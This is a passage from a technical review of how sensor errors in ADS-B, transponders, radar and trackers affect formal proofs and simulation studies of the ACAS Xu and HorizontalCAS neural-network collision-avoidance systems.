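The team grouped neighbouring points in the table that had the same advisory and drew boxes around them. They then used Marabou, a neural network verifier, to check whether the network gave that advisory throughout each box. If the network did not, the program split the box into four and tried again, until the sides were 5% of the full range of each input. If a box of that size still contained a wrong advisory, the program counted the whole box as non-robust. For the intruder's speed, 5% of the range is 60 ft/s, so a small fault could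 make a fairly large box count as non-robust.

The tests covered 36,375 boxes from 45 networks, about 1% of the total. In the median network, 99.66% of the tested volume was robust. The figure was above 95% in 41 of the 45 networks, but only 67.03% in one.

These percentages do not measure how often a sensor error would leave the advisory unchanged. Each box contains only points with the same advisory, and the gaps between boxes include the boundaries where the advisory changes. Irfan and colleagues left the boundaries out because no network can be robust there. But sensor error matters most at the boundaries, where HorizontalCAS could alternate between left and right. A network could be 100% robust in this test and still reverse its advisory after a small error near a boundary.

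The team also ran the cell-based closed-loop analysis, with the ownship at 186 ft/s, the intruder at 142 ft/s and no sensor error. A grid of 6.86 million cells was too coarse to give a proof. With 34.6 million cells, the team proved that the aircraft would be at least 1,000 ft apart when they lost vertical separation. The same analysis of the original table guaranteed a minimum of only 781 ft, so the compression did not weaken the guarantee in this case.

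Irfan and colleagues conclude that the networks avoid an NMAC even though they are not robust everywhere. This holds for exact inputs because the analysis covers every faulty advisory that the closed loop can reach. It does not show that the closed loop would also correct for sensor errors, because a wrong estimate could make the network give an advisory that the analysis did not cover for the true state.

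### Position noise without a stated bound

In *Assured Collision Avoidance for Learned Controllers*, Puthumanaillam, Vora and colleagues include sensor noise in a closed-loop study of the prototype. Their program uses nnenum to find the possible advisories and Verse to calculate where the aircraft could go under each one. It repeats these steps every second, with the intruder flying straight and both aircraft at fixed speeds.

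The noise applies only to the intruder's position. It follows a normal distribution with an "arbitrarily chosen" mean and variance, and the paper gives neither value. Because a normal distribution has no maximum, a bounded set of inputs cannot contain every possible error. The analyst has to cut the distribution off at some limit, and the paper does not give one.

An error exceeds three standard deviations about 0.27% of the time. If errors were independent from one second to the next, about 23% of 96-second encounters would include at least one error that large. Even a proof that allows errors of up to three standard deviations would not cover those encounters, although one larger error need not cause an NMAC.

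Puthumanaillam and colleagues analyse two encounters in which the ownship can start anywhere along a line 2,000 ft long. In the first, the ownship flies at 148 ft/s and the intruder at 579 ft/s. None of the ownship's possible paths crosses the intruder's path, and they call the encounter safe. In the second, the ownship flies at 690 ft/s and the intruder at 1,147 ft/s, and about half of the ownship's calculated paths cross the intruder's.

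Crossing paths is not the same as an NMAC, because two aircraft can cross the same point at different times or come within 500 ft of each other without their paths crossing. Verse also uses simulations to estimate how much small changes can affect a trajectory, so its guarantee is statistical and weaker than that of the cell-based method. The study therefore illustrates how to combine the two tools but does not prove the prototype safe for any particular size of sensor error.

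In their 2023 benchmark, Sheikhi and Bak proposed but did not run a clearer test, with a position disturbance of 100 ft for each aircraft. If the two errors point in opposite directions, the relative position is wrong by 200 ft, which is 5% of the distance when the aircraft are 4,000 ft apart. The test is therefore milder than the HorizontalCAS experiment at longer distances and more severe at shorter ones. Sheikhi and Bak did not specify whether the disturbance stays constant or changes every second, although the phantom-aircraft argument shows that this can make a large difference. They also gave no example of velocity noise.

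The benchmark's basic cases already fail with perfect measurements, so the 100 ft variant would be more useful in encounters that the prototype handles safely without noise, such as those at the HorizontalCAS speeds. An analyst could start with a small disturbance and increase it until the proof fails, as Julian and Kochenderfer did with the pilot's acceleration.

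## Do ADS-B, radar and tracker errors stay within such bounds?

These errors usually stay within such bounds, but a proof holds only if they never exceed them, and the rules for these sensors don't guarantee that. The rules specify how accurate a sensor must normally be and, for ADS-B positions, how rarely a larger error may occur. Some of the most serious failures, such as a track that appears late or merges two aircraft, can't be described by an error radius.

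### ADS-B

An aircraft that broadcasts ADS-B also broadcasts several measures of how good its data are. Section 91.227 of the US aviation regulations, available online as eCFR's *Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast (ADS-B) Out equipment performance requirements*, sets these limits for aircraft that must carry the equipment:

| Measure | What it describes | US limit | Converted |
|---|---|---|---|
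| NACp (navigation accuracy category for position) | accuracy of the reported position | under 0.05 nautical miles | 304 ft |
| NACv (navigation accuracy category for velocity) | accuracy of the reported velocity | under 10 m/s | 33 ft/s |
| NIC (navigation integrity category) | a containment radius around the reported position | under 0.2 nautical miles | 1,215 ft |
| SIL (source integrity level) | probability that the position error exceeds the containment radius | at most 10⁻⁷ per flight hour or per sample | 1 in 10 million |
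| SDA (system design assurance) | probability that a malfunction causes the aircraft to transmit false or misleading data | at most 10⁻⁵ per flight hour | 1 in 100,000 |

The technical standards behind the rule define NACp and NACv by 95% error bounds, although the rule's text gives no percentage. An aircraft that just meets the position limit should therefore be within 304 ft of its reported position 95% of the time. Many satellite receivers are much more accurate.

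Other countries set looser limits. Aircraft broadcast these measures as category numbers, and the US position limit corresponds to NACp 8. New Zealand's notice *ADS-B system performance requirements* accepts NACp 5, which allows an error of up to half a nautical mile (3,038 ft). A bound taken from the US rule would not hold for an intruder that meets only New Zealand's.

The ACAS Xa tracker is more conservative than the US rule. The best category it uses is 7, which corresponds to 0.1 nautical miles, so the smallest error radius it assumes is 608 ft.

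Delay adds further error. Under the US rule, a position may be up to two seconds old when the aircraft transmits it. The aircraft must correct for any delay beyond 0.6 seconds by extrapolating its position to the time of transmission. With 0.6 seconds uncorrected, the reported position of an intruder flying at 600 ft/s can be 360 ft behind its true position, which is more than the 304 ft allowed for accuracy. At the HorizontalCAS intruder speed of 185 ft/s, the lag is 111 ft.

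If the intruder flies straight and the delay is constant, the intruder appears to follow its real path slightly late, which produces a constant position error. If the delay varies, the reported position jumps forwards and backwards along the path.

### Transponder replies

Range is the most precise part of a transponder measurement. Radio waves travel about one foot per nanosecond, and the signal goes out and back, so a timing error of 100 nanoseconds changes the measured range by about 49 ft. If a transponder takes 0.25 microseconds longer to reply than the ownship assumes, the intruder appears about 123 ft too far away at every distance. Averaging over many replies would not remove this error, because every reply is late by the same amount.

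Bearing measurements are much less accurate. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, recommends that bearing errors in systems such as TCAS II stay within 10 degrees root mean square, and cautions that this accuracy is not sufficient for horizontal advisories. At a range of 10,000 ft, a 10-degree error shifts the intruder's estimated position about 1,740 ft sideways. An ACAS Xu installation with bearings no better than this would need another data source, or heavy filtering, to stay near the 5% bound in the HorizontalCAS experiment.

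The altitude step size depends on the intruder's equipment. The Civil Aviation Authority of Fiji's *Aeronautical Telecommunications Volume IV* (2026), which adopts ICAO's standards as national rules, requires newer (Mode S) transponders to report altitude in 25 ft steps if the aircraft's altitude source is that precise, and in 100 ft steps otherwise. Its table of 100 ft codes assigns the same code to every altitude from 63,350 to 63,450 ft, so rounding can shift the reported altitude by up to 50 ft, or 12.5 ft with 25 ft steps.

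Unlike the other errors, the rounding error in reported altitude is bounded, because it can never exceed half a step. Altimeter error adds to it, but weather has little effect on the altitude difference between two aircraft, since all transponders report altitude relative to the same standard pressure.

A 50 ft error is half the vertical limit for an NMAC. If the aircraft are closing vertically at 4 ft/s, the error also changes tau by 12.5 seconds, which is enough to select a different HorizontalCAS network.

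According to Katz and colleagues, TCAS interrogates other aircraft once a second or once every five seconds, depending on the threat level. The tracker has to extrapolate between replies. Two aircraft meeting head-on at the HorizontalCAS speeds come 1,925 ft closer in five seconds.

### Air-to-air radar

The radar matters most for intruders without a transponder, for which there may be no second source to check it against. It measures range from the echo's delay, and range rate (how quickly the distance is changing) from the shift in the echo's frequency. The required accuracies are in standards that RTCA sells, and none of the closed-loop studies of these networks uses them. The figures below therefore use assumed angle errors of half a degree, one degree and two degrees to show how such errors would affect a proof.

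An angle error causes a sideways position error that grows with distance. A one-degree error shifts the estimated position by about 175 ft at a range of 10,000 ft and 698 ft at 40,000 ft.

It also makes the intruder's sideways velocity hard to estimate. Range rate measures only motion along the line between the two aircraft, so the tracker must infer sideways motion from changes in angle. If the angle error has a standard deviation of one degree and is independent between measurements, two measurements taken five seconds apart at a range of 10,000 ft give a sideways speed with a standard deviation of about 49 ft/s. Fitting a straight line to ten measurements, one a second, reduces this to about 19 ft/s. But the fit is valid only while the intruder flies straight. If the intruder starts to turn, the older measurements bias the estimate.

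If the radar has a constant angle error, or bias, such as always placing the intruder one degree too far to the right of the ownship's nose, the direction of the position error turns with the ownship. The earlier argument that a constant position error is fairly harmless does not apply directly, because it holds only if the error keeps the same compass direction.

Detection range depends on how well the intruder reflects radar. The strength of the echo falls with the fourth power of distance, so if a radar can detect an airliner at 8 nautical miles, it would detect an aircraft that reflects one-sixteenth as much at 4. At a closing speed of 1,300 ft/s, as in the head-on case in Clavière and colleagues' model, that leaves about 19 seconds before the aircraft meet. An intruder that overtakes from behind may never enter the radar's field of view.

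Katz and colleagues note that radar and infrared sensors can be difficult to model, which makes it harder to justify any particular error bound for them.

### Comparing these errors with the 5% bound

In the 5% experiment, the allowed position error grew in proportion to distance. The table compares it with the sensor errors, all in feet. The radar and transponder figures are sideways errors.

| Error | At 10,000 ft | At 40,000 ft |
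|---|---|---|
| 5% of range, in each direction | 500 | 2,000 |
| ADS-B position of the intruder (US limit) | 304 | 304 |
| ADS-B position of the intruder plus the same error for the ownship, in opposite directions | 608 | 608 |
| Radar angle error of 0.5 degrees | 87 | 349 |
| Radar angle error of 1 degree | 175 | 698 |
| Radar angle error of 2 degrees | 349 | 1,396 |
| Transponder bearing error of 10 degrees | 1,736 | 6,946 |
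| NMAC radius, for comparison | 500 | 500 |

The 5% bound suits radar fairly well because the error it allows and radar's position error both grow with distance. An angle error of less than about 2.9 degrees stays within the bound at every distance.

ADS-B position error, by contrast, is the same at every distance, so the 5% bound is more than six times too generous at 40,000 ft and too strict within one nautical mile, where 5% of the range is less than 304 ft. In a head-on encounter at the HorizontalCAS speeds, the aircraft cover that last mile in about 16 seconds. The ownship's satellite position can also be wrong. If both aircraft have the largest error the accuracy requirement allows, in opposite directions, the 5% bound is too strict within two nautical miles.

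The failed 5% proof is therefore weak evidence about ADS-B. Many of the reversals in that analysis may require errors of 1,000 or 2,000 ft at long range, which ADS-B would rarely produce. Enlarging every HorizontalCAS cell by the same distance, such as 304 or 608 ft, and repeating the analysis would be a better test for ADS-B. The proof could still fail, because a fixed error is more severe than a 5% error when the aircraft are closest together.

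The HorizontalCAS proof that assumes no errors still holds for constant errors of up to 546 ft. This is enough for an error of 304 ft in the intruder's position, but not for a combined error of 608 ft.

### What a permitted velocity error does

The position error caused by a velocity error is small at first but grows with prediction time. At the US limit of 10 m/s, a 20-second prediction is wrong by 200 m, or 656 ft. If the system predicts that the aircraft will end up 1,000 ft apart, they could end up 344 ft apart, which is an NMAC. The ownship's velocity also comes from a satellite receiver, and an equal error in the opposite direction would double the position error to 1,312 ft.

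Collision-avoidance systems have to look at least this far ahead. In the minutes of the RTCA meeting that reviewed the final draft of the ACAS Xu standard (*Special Committee 147*, 2020), a participant recalls that ACAS Xu alerted about 28 or 29 seconds before closest approach in a comparison at higher altitudes. Over 28 seconds, a velocity error of 10 m/s adds up to 919 ft.

The scores the networks learned depend on where the aircraft are likely to go, although the networks do not explicitly calculate a future position. The same velocity error also affects their heading input. If the 33 ft/s error is entirely sideways, it can make the heading wrong by 10 degrees for an intruder flying at 185 ft/s and by 33 degrees for a slow one flying at 60 ft/s.

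A HorizontalCAS proof that allowed for this error would have to search about 21 degrees of heading for each one-degree cell. The next velocity category requires an error of less than 3 m/s, which would reduce the search to about 7 degrees and the 20-second displacement to 197 ft. An analyst could therefore first prove a weaker claim that covers only intruders broadcasting at least this category.

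### Why a 95% figure is not a bound

Suppose a proof uses 304 ft as its error bound, and the intruder's position error exceeds this radius 5% of the time. The HorizontalCAS analysis starts 80 seconds before vertical separation is lost, and the system chooses an advisory every second. If the errors were independent, the probability that all 80 positions fall within the radius would be:

0.95⁸⁰ ≈ 0.017

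The proof would cover fewer than 2% of such encounters from beginning to end. On average, four of the 80 positions would fall outside the radius. Most of the uncovered encounters could still end safely, but the proof wouldn't show that they do.

To cover all 80 positions in 99% of encounters, each position would have to fall within the radius with a probability of about 99.987%. If the errors follow a normal distribution that is equally wide in every direction, the radius would have to grow from 304 to about 526 ft. This calculation depends on the far tail of the distribution, where equipment faults and reflected signals often make large errors more common than the normal distribution predicts.

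Real errors are not independent either. A satellite receiver that is 200 ft off now will probably be off by a similar amount a second later. The probability that all 80 positions stay within the radius depends on how long an error lasts:

| How the error behaves | Probability that all 80 positions are within the 95% radius |
|---|---|
| New independent error every second | 1.7% |
| New independent error every 20 seconds | 81% |
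| Same error for the whole encounter | 95% |

Errors that are correlated over time stay within the bound in more encounters than independent errors do, but when they exceed it, they may do so for the whole encounter instead of for a second or two.

Correlated errors also make the tracker less useful, because averaging reduces them less. In the normal model, a 95% radius of 304 ft means a standard deviation of about 124 ft in each direction. Averaging 25 measurements with independent errors would reduce that to about 25 ft, but if all 25 share the same error, the average has that error too. A tracker that assumes independence would still compute a standard deviation of about 25 ft, and its weighted samples would lie too close together.

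A lasting error is less likely than a rapidly changing one to make the advisory alternate between left and right, so two sensors with the same 95% radius can affect safety very differently.

### What an integrity limit adds

NIC and SIL deal with the errors that a 95% figure leaves out. The US limits require a containment radius of less than 1,215 ft and a probability of at most 1 in 10 million that the position error exceeds it. If this probability applies to each sample, the chance of at least one such error in 80 samples is at most:

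80 × 10⁻⁷ = 8 × 10⁻⁶

This bound is 8 in a million. It holds whether or not the errors are correlated, because the probability that at least one of several events occurs cannot exceed the sum of their probabilities. For a 95% figure, the same sum is 80 × 0.05 = 4, which is useless as a bound because no probability can exceed 1.

An analyst could combine this result with a bounded-error proof to get a strong probabilistic guarantee. If the proof showed that no position error within the containment radius could cause an NMAC, larger errors would cause NMACs in at most 8 of every million encounters of this length.

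The integrity radius is reliable enough to use in a proof but too large. An error of 1,215 ft is more than 12% of the distance between aircraft 10,000 ft apart. It also exceeds the 1,046 ft minimum separation in the error-free HorizontalCAS proof, so that proof could not rule out an NMAC even if the error never changed. The accuracy radius is small enough to be useful, but it is not reliable enough for a proof.

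Better equipment can meet one of the higher NIC categories, which has a containment radius of less than 75 m (246 ft). If both aircraft met it, their relative position would be wrong by at most 492 ft, even if their errors pointed in opposite directions. This is within the 546 ft that the HorizontalCAS proof allows for a constant error. Errors that change during the encounter still need to be analyzed.

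The ownship may also be relying on an integrity radius that is out of date, because the other aircraft has up to 12 seconds to broadcast a change in NIC. It has up to 10 seconds for a change in NACp or NACv. In 12 seconds, two aircraft meeting head-on at the HorizontalCAS speeds come 4,620 ft closer.

Another gap is that SIL describes only errors in the position source, while SDA covers malfunctions that make the aircraft transmit false or misleading data. The US limit for SDA is 100 times higher than the limit for SIL when both are per flight hour, so a safety calculation that used only SIL could leave out the larger part of the permitted risk.

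The US rule sets an accuracy limit for velocity but no containment limit, so it does not specify how often the velocity error may be much larger than 10 m/s. A proof that includes velocity error would need a bound from another source, such as a consistency check between successive positions.

### Failures without an error radius

Even when the sensors are accurate, the networks can receive wrong or missing inputs if the tracker has the wrong track or none. Suppose two aircraft are 3,000 ft apart and the tracker swaps them. Both position estimates are then wrong by about 3,000 ft, even if each sensor is accurate to within 50 ft. The size of this error depends on how far apart the aircraft are.

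ACAS Xu's developers had to correct such problems late in the process. Two of the changes to the tracker that RTCA lists concern tracks from different sources that belonged to one aircraft but that the tracker could wrongly separate:

- At close range, small differences in bearing could separate the tracks. The same angular uncertainty covers less and less distance as the intruder approaches, so the tracker could treat a small disagreement as evidence of two aircraft. The developers now apply the range uncertainty in all directions, which stops the estimate of uncertainty from collapsing.
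- Radar tracks often went without new measurements, and separated from other tracks of the same aircraft, when both aircraft were manoeuvring. The developers increased the assumed radar uncertainty and the thresholds for rejecting outliers, to allow for bias.

The second problem arose during manoeuvres, when the ownship is most likely to depend on a correct track. Another correction was to the function that keeps angles between −180 and 180 degrees, which had precision problems when programmers implemented it in languages other than Julia. Bak and Tran suspect that a similar problem in the prototype networks, a jump between these two angles, caused one of their NMACs.

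Some tracks do not belong to any aircraft. These false tracks can cause an unnecessary turn, possibly towards a real aircraft. ICAO's *Proposals for the amendment of Annex 10, Volume IV* (2020), which set out rules for ACAS Xa and its variant Xo, also corrected the limits on false tracks. The limit rose from 1% to 1.2% for older transponders. For Mode S transponders, it rose from one in a million to one in a thousand, because a review had found the existing figures incorrect. A safety calculation that used the earlier Mode S limit could have underestimated the rate of false tracks a thousandfold.

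Tracks can also start late. ICAO notes that an intruder may already meet the criteria for an avoidance advisory when the system first establishes its track. Asmar and Kochenderfer's vertical logic blocks advisories for the first three seconds of a track, and a similar rule would delay the advisory further. At a closing speed of 1,300 ft/s, the aircraft come 3,900 ft closer in those three seconds.

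An existing track can also lose essential data. ICAO explains that an advisory may end because the intruder's transponder stops reporting altitude during the conflict. The intruder may still be on a collision course when the advisory disappears.

The error from old data grows with time. When the tracker receives no new measurements, it extrapolates the intruder's path in a straight line. If an intruder flying at 600 ft/s starts to turn at 3 degrees a second just after the last measurement, the estimated position is wrong by about 390 ft after 5 seconds and about 1,560 ft after 10.

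A larger error bound would be a poor way to include these failures in a proof. To cover a missing track, for example, the algorithm would have to allow "clear of conflict" in every cell. If it did so for the whole encounter, the proof would fail, because the ownship might never turn. A more promising approach would be to limit how long a track can be missing and record the seconds since the last update, much as Julian and Kochenderfer recorded recent advisories to account for pilot delay. The result would then depend on a limit engineers could test, such as "no track is missing for more than three seconds".

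### False alerts when the source changes

Jumps in ADS-B data have caused TCAS II to issue false advisories. The problem arose with hybrid surveillance, an optional feature that tracks distant aircraft by ADS-B to reduce radio congestion, then switches to transponder interrogation when they become a possible threat. The switch can disturb the track.

The FAA's *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System II (TCAS II) Spurious Resolution Advisories* (2015), a notice to aircraft operators, describes a number of false advisories in Europe. All involved Airbus A320-family aircraft with the same model of TCAS unit. The false advisories seemed to occur only when another aircraft was crossing 5 to 7 nautical miles behind. There was no risk of collision in any of the reported cases.

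Drozdowski (2018) describes one such event in *Investigating RAs*, a bulletin from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL. An Airbus A319 cruising at about 37,000 ft passed 6.7 nautical miles in front of an A320 at the same altitude. The A319's TCAS issued an advisory to descend. The crew followed it correctly and had descended 800 ft by the time it ended. The A320's TCAS issued no alert.

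Investigators traced the anomaly to a tracking delay while TCAS switched between sources. The delay caused the track to jump, and TCAS calculated that the other aircraft was approaching faster than it was. ICAO attributes the jumps in ADS-B position to varying processing delays in the avionics.

By a rough calculation, the estimated closing speed may have been about 400 ft/s too high, which is 12 times the velocity error that the US rule allows. The longest nominal warning time in TCAS is 35 seconds, and an aircraft 6.7 nautical miles away would have to close at about 1,160 ft/s to arrive in that time. The A319 was crossing in front of the A320, so the actual closing speed was roughly the A320's own speed, or 760 ft/s if it was flying at a typical cruising speed. The real TCAS calculation includes a distance margin, so the error could have been somewhat smaller.

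The jump was a brief tracking error, but it led to a descent that lasted at least 35 seconds because TCAS does not end an advisory until the distance between the aircraft is clearly increasing.

Drozdowski also describes a false alert caused by an altitude error. An A320 at about 16,000 ft received an advisory to climb because of an Embraer 190 6,000 ft below it and 1.2 nautical miles away horizontally. The Embraer's transponder appears to have briefly reported 15,500 ft, an error of about 5,500 ft. Investigators could not determine the cause. The error was about 110 times the 50 ft maximum that rounding to 100 ft steps can produce.

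All these cases are false alerts in TCAS II, not missed alerts in ACAS Xu. Missed alerts may be absent partly because pilots and controllers notice an advisory against an aircraft miles away, but might not notice that a jump had delayed an advisory unless the aircraft came very close. ACAS Xu averages over weighted samples, which could reduce the effect of a jump, but only if the tracker increases its uncertainty when the source changes.

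### How ACAS X checks ADS-B and handles degraded data

ICAO's proposed rules for ACAS Xa require the system to validate ADS-B tracks against transponder replies and to return to transponder measurements if a track fails validation. A separate proposal for TCAS II requires protection against leftover ADS-B data when the system switches to interrogation, to prevent the false alerts described above. In March 2022, ICAO's Council adopted the amendment that introduced ACAS Xa and Xo (*Adoption of Amendment 91 to Annex 10, Volume IV*, 2022).

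Validation is good at catching large faults, such as a reported position several miles from the true one. It is less useful for small sideways errors because the transponder bearing is imprecise. If the bearing can be wrong by 10 degrees, a comparison at a range of 10,000 ft cannot reliably detect a sideways ADS-B error of several hundred feet, which is enough to matter for an NMAC. The range comparison is far more precise, but it only detects errors along the line between the aircraft.

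When the system returns to transponder measurements, the error bound also changes during the encounter. At 10,000 ft, the sideways error could rise from about 300 ft to more than 1,700 ft. A proof based on ADS-B accuracy would then no longer apply, even though the system is working as intended. An intruder that only the radar can detect has no transponder to interrogate, so it can't be checked this way.

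According to RTCA, the appendix on degraded surveillance in DO-386, the ACAS Xu standard, was overhauled specifically for ACAS Xu, and the requirements in the radar appendix were confirmed. Other revisions added a flag that marks the ownship's data as degraded, changed how long the tracker may continue without a new barometric altitude for the ownship, and aligned the TRM's handling of degraded surveillance with a table in the standard.

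At the same meeting, Garfield Dean, who represented the European working group, asked what would happen if the delay in ADS-B data varied. Adam Panken, who presented the tracker changes, replied that the developers had studied the delay and discussed the analysis in the appendix on degraded surveillance. When asked whether the delay could reach 600 milliseconds, the largest uncorrected delay under the US rule, he said that the analysis included delays of that kind. For a proof, the variation in delay matters as much as the maximum. If an intruder flies at 600 ft/s and its delay changes from zero to 0.6 seconds between two reports one second apart, it appears to move only 240 ft, and a simple speed estimate from the two positions would be 360 ft/s too low.

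## What do statistical methods show about sensor error that the proofs do not?

Simulation can show how often sensor error leads to an NMAC, whereas a bounded-error proof either rules one out or is inconclusive. Simulation can also include the tracker and the averaging over weighted samples, which the proofs leave out. In one set of simulated encounters with the standardised ACAS Xu, sensor error usually helped the aircraft stay well clear of each other, but it also caused NMACs when the remote pilots followed only the horizontal advisories. These results are not guarantees, and they depend on how the researchers modelled the errors.

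### How developers validated ACAS Xu

Developers validate collision-avoidance systems mainly by fast-time simulation of very large numbers of short encounters. An encounter model generates each one by randomly drawing a realistic combination of speeds, headings, turns and climbs. According to Katz and colleagues, the models in use when work on ACAS X began came from nine months of US radar tracks. Stroeve reports that the developers of ACAS Xu also used models of crewed traffic because there were too few radar recordings of unmanned aircraft.

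The main safety measure is the risk ratio:

risk ratio = P(NMAC with the system) / P(NMAC without the system)

The estimates for TCAS II quoted earlier correspond to risk ratios of about 0.125 with one aircraft equipped and 0.016 with both. Katz and colleagues give no risk ratio for ACAS Xu. A risk ratio includes any NMACs that the system causes, but does not show how many there are.

NMACs are rare, so the simulations have to be large. EUROCONTROL's *European ACAS Xa CP1 validation report* (2022) reports simulations of close encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours. If N independent runs produce no NMAC, the 95% upper limit on the probability of an NMAC per run is about 3/N, so showing that it is below one in a billion takes about three billion runs. Importance sampling reduces this number by generating dangerous encounters more often than they really occur and giving each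 one less weight. For example, if one kind of encounter is generated 100 times too often, each NMAC in it counts as one-hundredth of an NMAC.

Trials with people test the assumptions about pilots used in the simulations. *UAS Pilot Assessments of Display and Alerting* (Smith, Rorie and colleagues, 2020) reports how sixteen participants assessed an early version of ACAS Xu. *The critical impact of remote pilot modelling in evaluation of detect-and-avoid systems* (Stroeve, Villanueva-Cañizares and Dean, 2024) summarises pilot response data from trials of an early version. Pilots took an average of 2.8 seconds to respond to an advisory and 17 seconds to respond to guidance on staying well clear, including time to consult air traffic control. They complied with 94% of first horizontal advisories, but with fewer than half from the fourth update onwards. Sensor errors that keep changing the advised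 turn could therefore make pilots less likely to follow it.

Flight tests cover far fewer encounters, because the aircraft must stay safely apart. The detailed figures from Katz and colleagues are for ACAS Xa, which was tested in 279 scripted encounters during development and then in nine months of flights across the United States. Such tests cannot measure the probability of an NMAC, but they help developers check their simulations and find faults in the tracker.

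### Why adding altimeter error afterwards is not enough

Validation studies have mostly simulated each encounter once, with perfect sensors, and added altimeter error to the result. Suppose each aircraft's altitude error has a standard deviation of 54 ft, the value that Stroeve's simulations use at 12,000 ft. The combined standard deviation σ is then about 76 ft. If the simulated aircraft pass within 500 ft horizontally and d feet vertically, the analyst calculates the probability of an NMAC as:

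P(NMAC | d) = Φ((100 − d) / σ) − Φ((−100 − d) / σ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For d = 200 ft, the result is about 9%. The calculation assumes that altimeter error changes only the final separation, not the advisories either aircraft receives. But the error is present throughout the encounter, so it can also change the advisories.

Stroeve gives an example with ACAS Xa in which both aircraft are descending and only one pilot responds. Without sensor error, the system advises that pilot to maintain the descent and, five seconds later, to climb instead. The aircraft pass 1,376 ft apart vertically, and the formula gives an NMAC probability of almost zero. But in a simulation with sensor error, the second advisory was to descend faster, and an NMAC followed.

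To measure the effect over many encounters, Stroeve compared the usual calculation with simulations that included altimeter bias from the start. The full simulations gave more NMACs:

| Type of encounter | TCAS II | ACAS Xa |
|---|---|---|
| Straight flight | no difference | no difference |
| Turns | 5.6% more | 63% more |
| Changes in vertical rate | 8.0% more | 20% more |
| Both | 5.8% more | 10% more |

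NMACs with ACAS Xa were rare in the turning encounters, so the 63% increase is very small in absolute terms. Stroeve suggests that the difference is larger for ACAS Xa than for TCAS II because the developers may have tuned ACAS Xa to simulations that used the same shortcut, but nobody has yet confirmed this.

### Sensor error in TCAS II and ACAS Xa

The comparison comes from a larger study at the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR). *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?* (Stroeve, 2023) describes that study in full. The simulation is agent-based, meaning it models each aircraft, sensor, avoidance system and pilot separately and lets them interact. It also uses the Monte Carlo method, repeating each encounter with new random errors.

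Stroeve used four sets of 50,000 encounters, each of which would have ended in an NMAC without a collision-avoidance system, and ran every encounter 20 times. The model included these errors:

| Measurement | Constant during the encounter (standard deviation) | Changing (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure altitude | about 54 ft | about 5 ft, correlated over time |
| Range to the intruder | 125 ft | 50 ft, new each time |
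| Bearing of the intruder | none | 12 to 18 degrees, new each time |

When aircraft flew straight paths, there were almost no NMACs, with or without sensor error. In encounters with changes in vertical rate, sensor error raised the probability of an NMAC by about 70% for TCAS II and 120% for ACAS Xa. In encounters that also had turns, the increases were about 25% for TCAS II and 75% for ACAS Xa. With all sensor errors included, ACAS Xa still had 11% to 13% fewer NMACs than TCAS II in both sets of maneuvering encounters.

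With turns alone, ACAS Xa had no NMACs in 50,000 error-free runs and about 5 per 100,000 with sensor error. But when turns were involved, it had fewer NMACs with errors in altitude, range and bearing than with altimeter bias alone. The additional errors changed which advisories the system gave and when, and these changes prevented more NMACs than they caused.

All these figures are for encounters in which both pilots respond in the standard way. When Stroeve varied pilot behaviour separately, it had a much larger effect than sensor error. In encounters with changes in vertical rate, the probability of an NMAC with ACAS Xa rose by a factor of 9.6 if one pilot never responded, compared with about 2.2 for sensor error.

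### Sensor error in ACAS Xu

The NLR results for ACAS Xu come from a smaller study by Stroeve and colleagues, who ran the standardised algorithms and tables. They simulated 72 encounters between two unmanned aircraft, both equipped with ACAS Xu, on exact collision courses at 8,000 ft. One aircraft flew at 120 knots and the other at 120 or 140. Their courses differed by 45, 90, 135 or 180 degrees, and each aircraft climbed, descended or flew level.

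The team simulated every encounter once without sensor error and ten times with it. The errors affected the ownship's altitude, heading and satellite-derived position, as well as its measurements of the intruder, including those from the air-to-air radar. The simulated remote pilots followed fixed rules with fixed delays, so any difference between the two sets of simulations comes from sensor error.

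Stroeve and colleagues report how often the aircraft lost well-clear separation. This means that they were within 450 ft vertically, were projected to pass within 4,000 ft horizontally, and had about 35 seconds or less before they met. For NMACs, the paper gives the closest approach in each set, scaled to the NMAC limits:

m = min over time of max(vertical distance / 100 ft, horizontal distance / 500 ft)

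A value below 1 means that at least one NMAC occurred. Six of the paper's 15 settings show the pattern:

| What the remote pilots follow | Loss of well clear, no error | Loss of well clear, with error | Smallest m, no error | Smallest m, with error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance and advisories, both dimensions | 1.4% | 0.8% | 5.34 | 5.21 |
| Guidance and advisories, turns only | 13.9% | 11.8% | 7.55 | 0.27 |
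| Advisories only, both dimensions | 75.0% | 69.4% | 4.15 | 2.87 |
| Advisories only, turns only | 87.5% | 89.2% | 2.53 | 0.43 |
| Guidance only, both dimensions, long delay | 9.7% | 4.2% | 0.55 | 2.49 |
| Guidance only, climbs and descents only, long delay | 23.6% | 13.5% | 0.04 | 0.08 |

Sensor error reduced losses of well clear in 14 of the 15 settings. Part of this benefit may come from the unusual symmetry of the encounters. Without errors, two identical systems on an exact collision course can keep making matching moves, and small random differences can break the pattern.

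The turns-only rows are the most relevant to the verified networks, which give only horizontal advisories. In both rows, NMACs occurred only with sensor error. Repeating the error-free runs would give the same results, so running more simulations alone does not explain these NMACs. But the paper gives only the closest approach, so there could have been one or many NMACs in 720 runs. No NMAC occurred with sensor error when the pilots used both dimensions.

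According to the paper's text, sensor error prevented NMACs when pilots followed only the guidance and responded slowly. The paper's table supports this in two of the three settings with such pilots. In the third, where pilots used only climbs and descents, the smallest m was still 0.08.

The study is also too small to measure a low risk. Even where no NMAC occurred in 720 runs, the 95% upper limit on the probability of one is about 3/720, or 1 in 240, for these encounters. Stroeve and colleagues did not intend the study as a complete validation of ACAS Xu.

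The simulations also showed a livelock, in which the aircraft keep changing course without getting past each other. In one encounter, two aircraft at 120 knots, on courses 45 degrees apart, both followed the well-clear guidance with a delay of about 4.5 seconds. Each turned away, returned towards its original course as soon as the guidance allowed, and had to turn away again. This continued until the simulation ended, five minutes after they would originally have met. Together, they flew an extra 53,400 ft horizontally. With sensor error, the aircraft got past each other in seven of ten runs.

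The alternating turns in this encounter began without any sensor error, and error often ended them, whereas in the failed HorizontalCAS proof sensor error could cause the alternation. The guidance does not coordinate the two aircraft, and the simulated pilots' returns to course contributed to the livelock. Real pilots would probably not keep turning back and forth. Stroeve, Tanevska and colleagues had remote pilots compare the current guidance, which indicates headings to avoid, with guidance that suggests a route (*User Evaluation by Remote Pilots of Two Types of Detect-and-Avoid Systems*, 2026).

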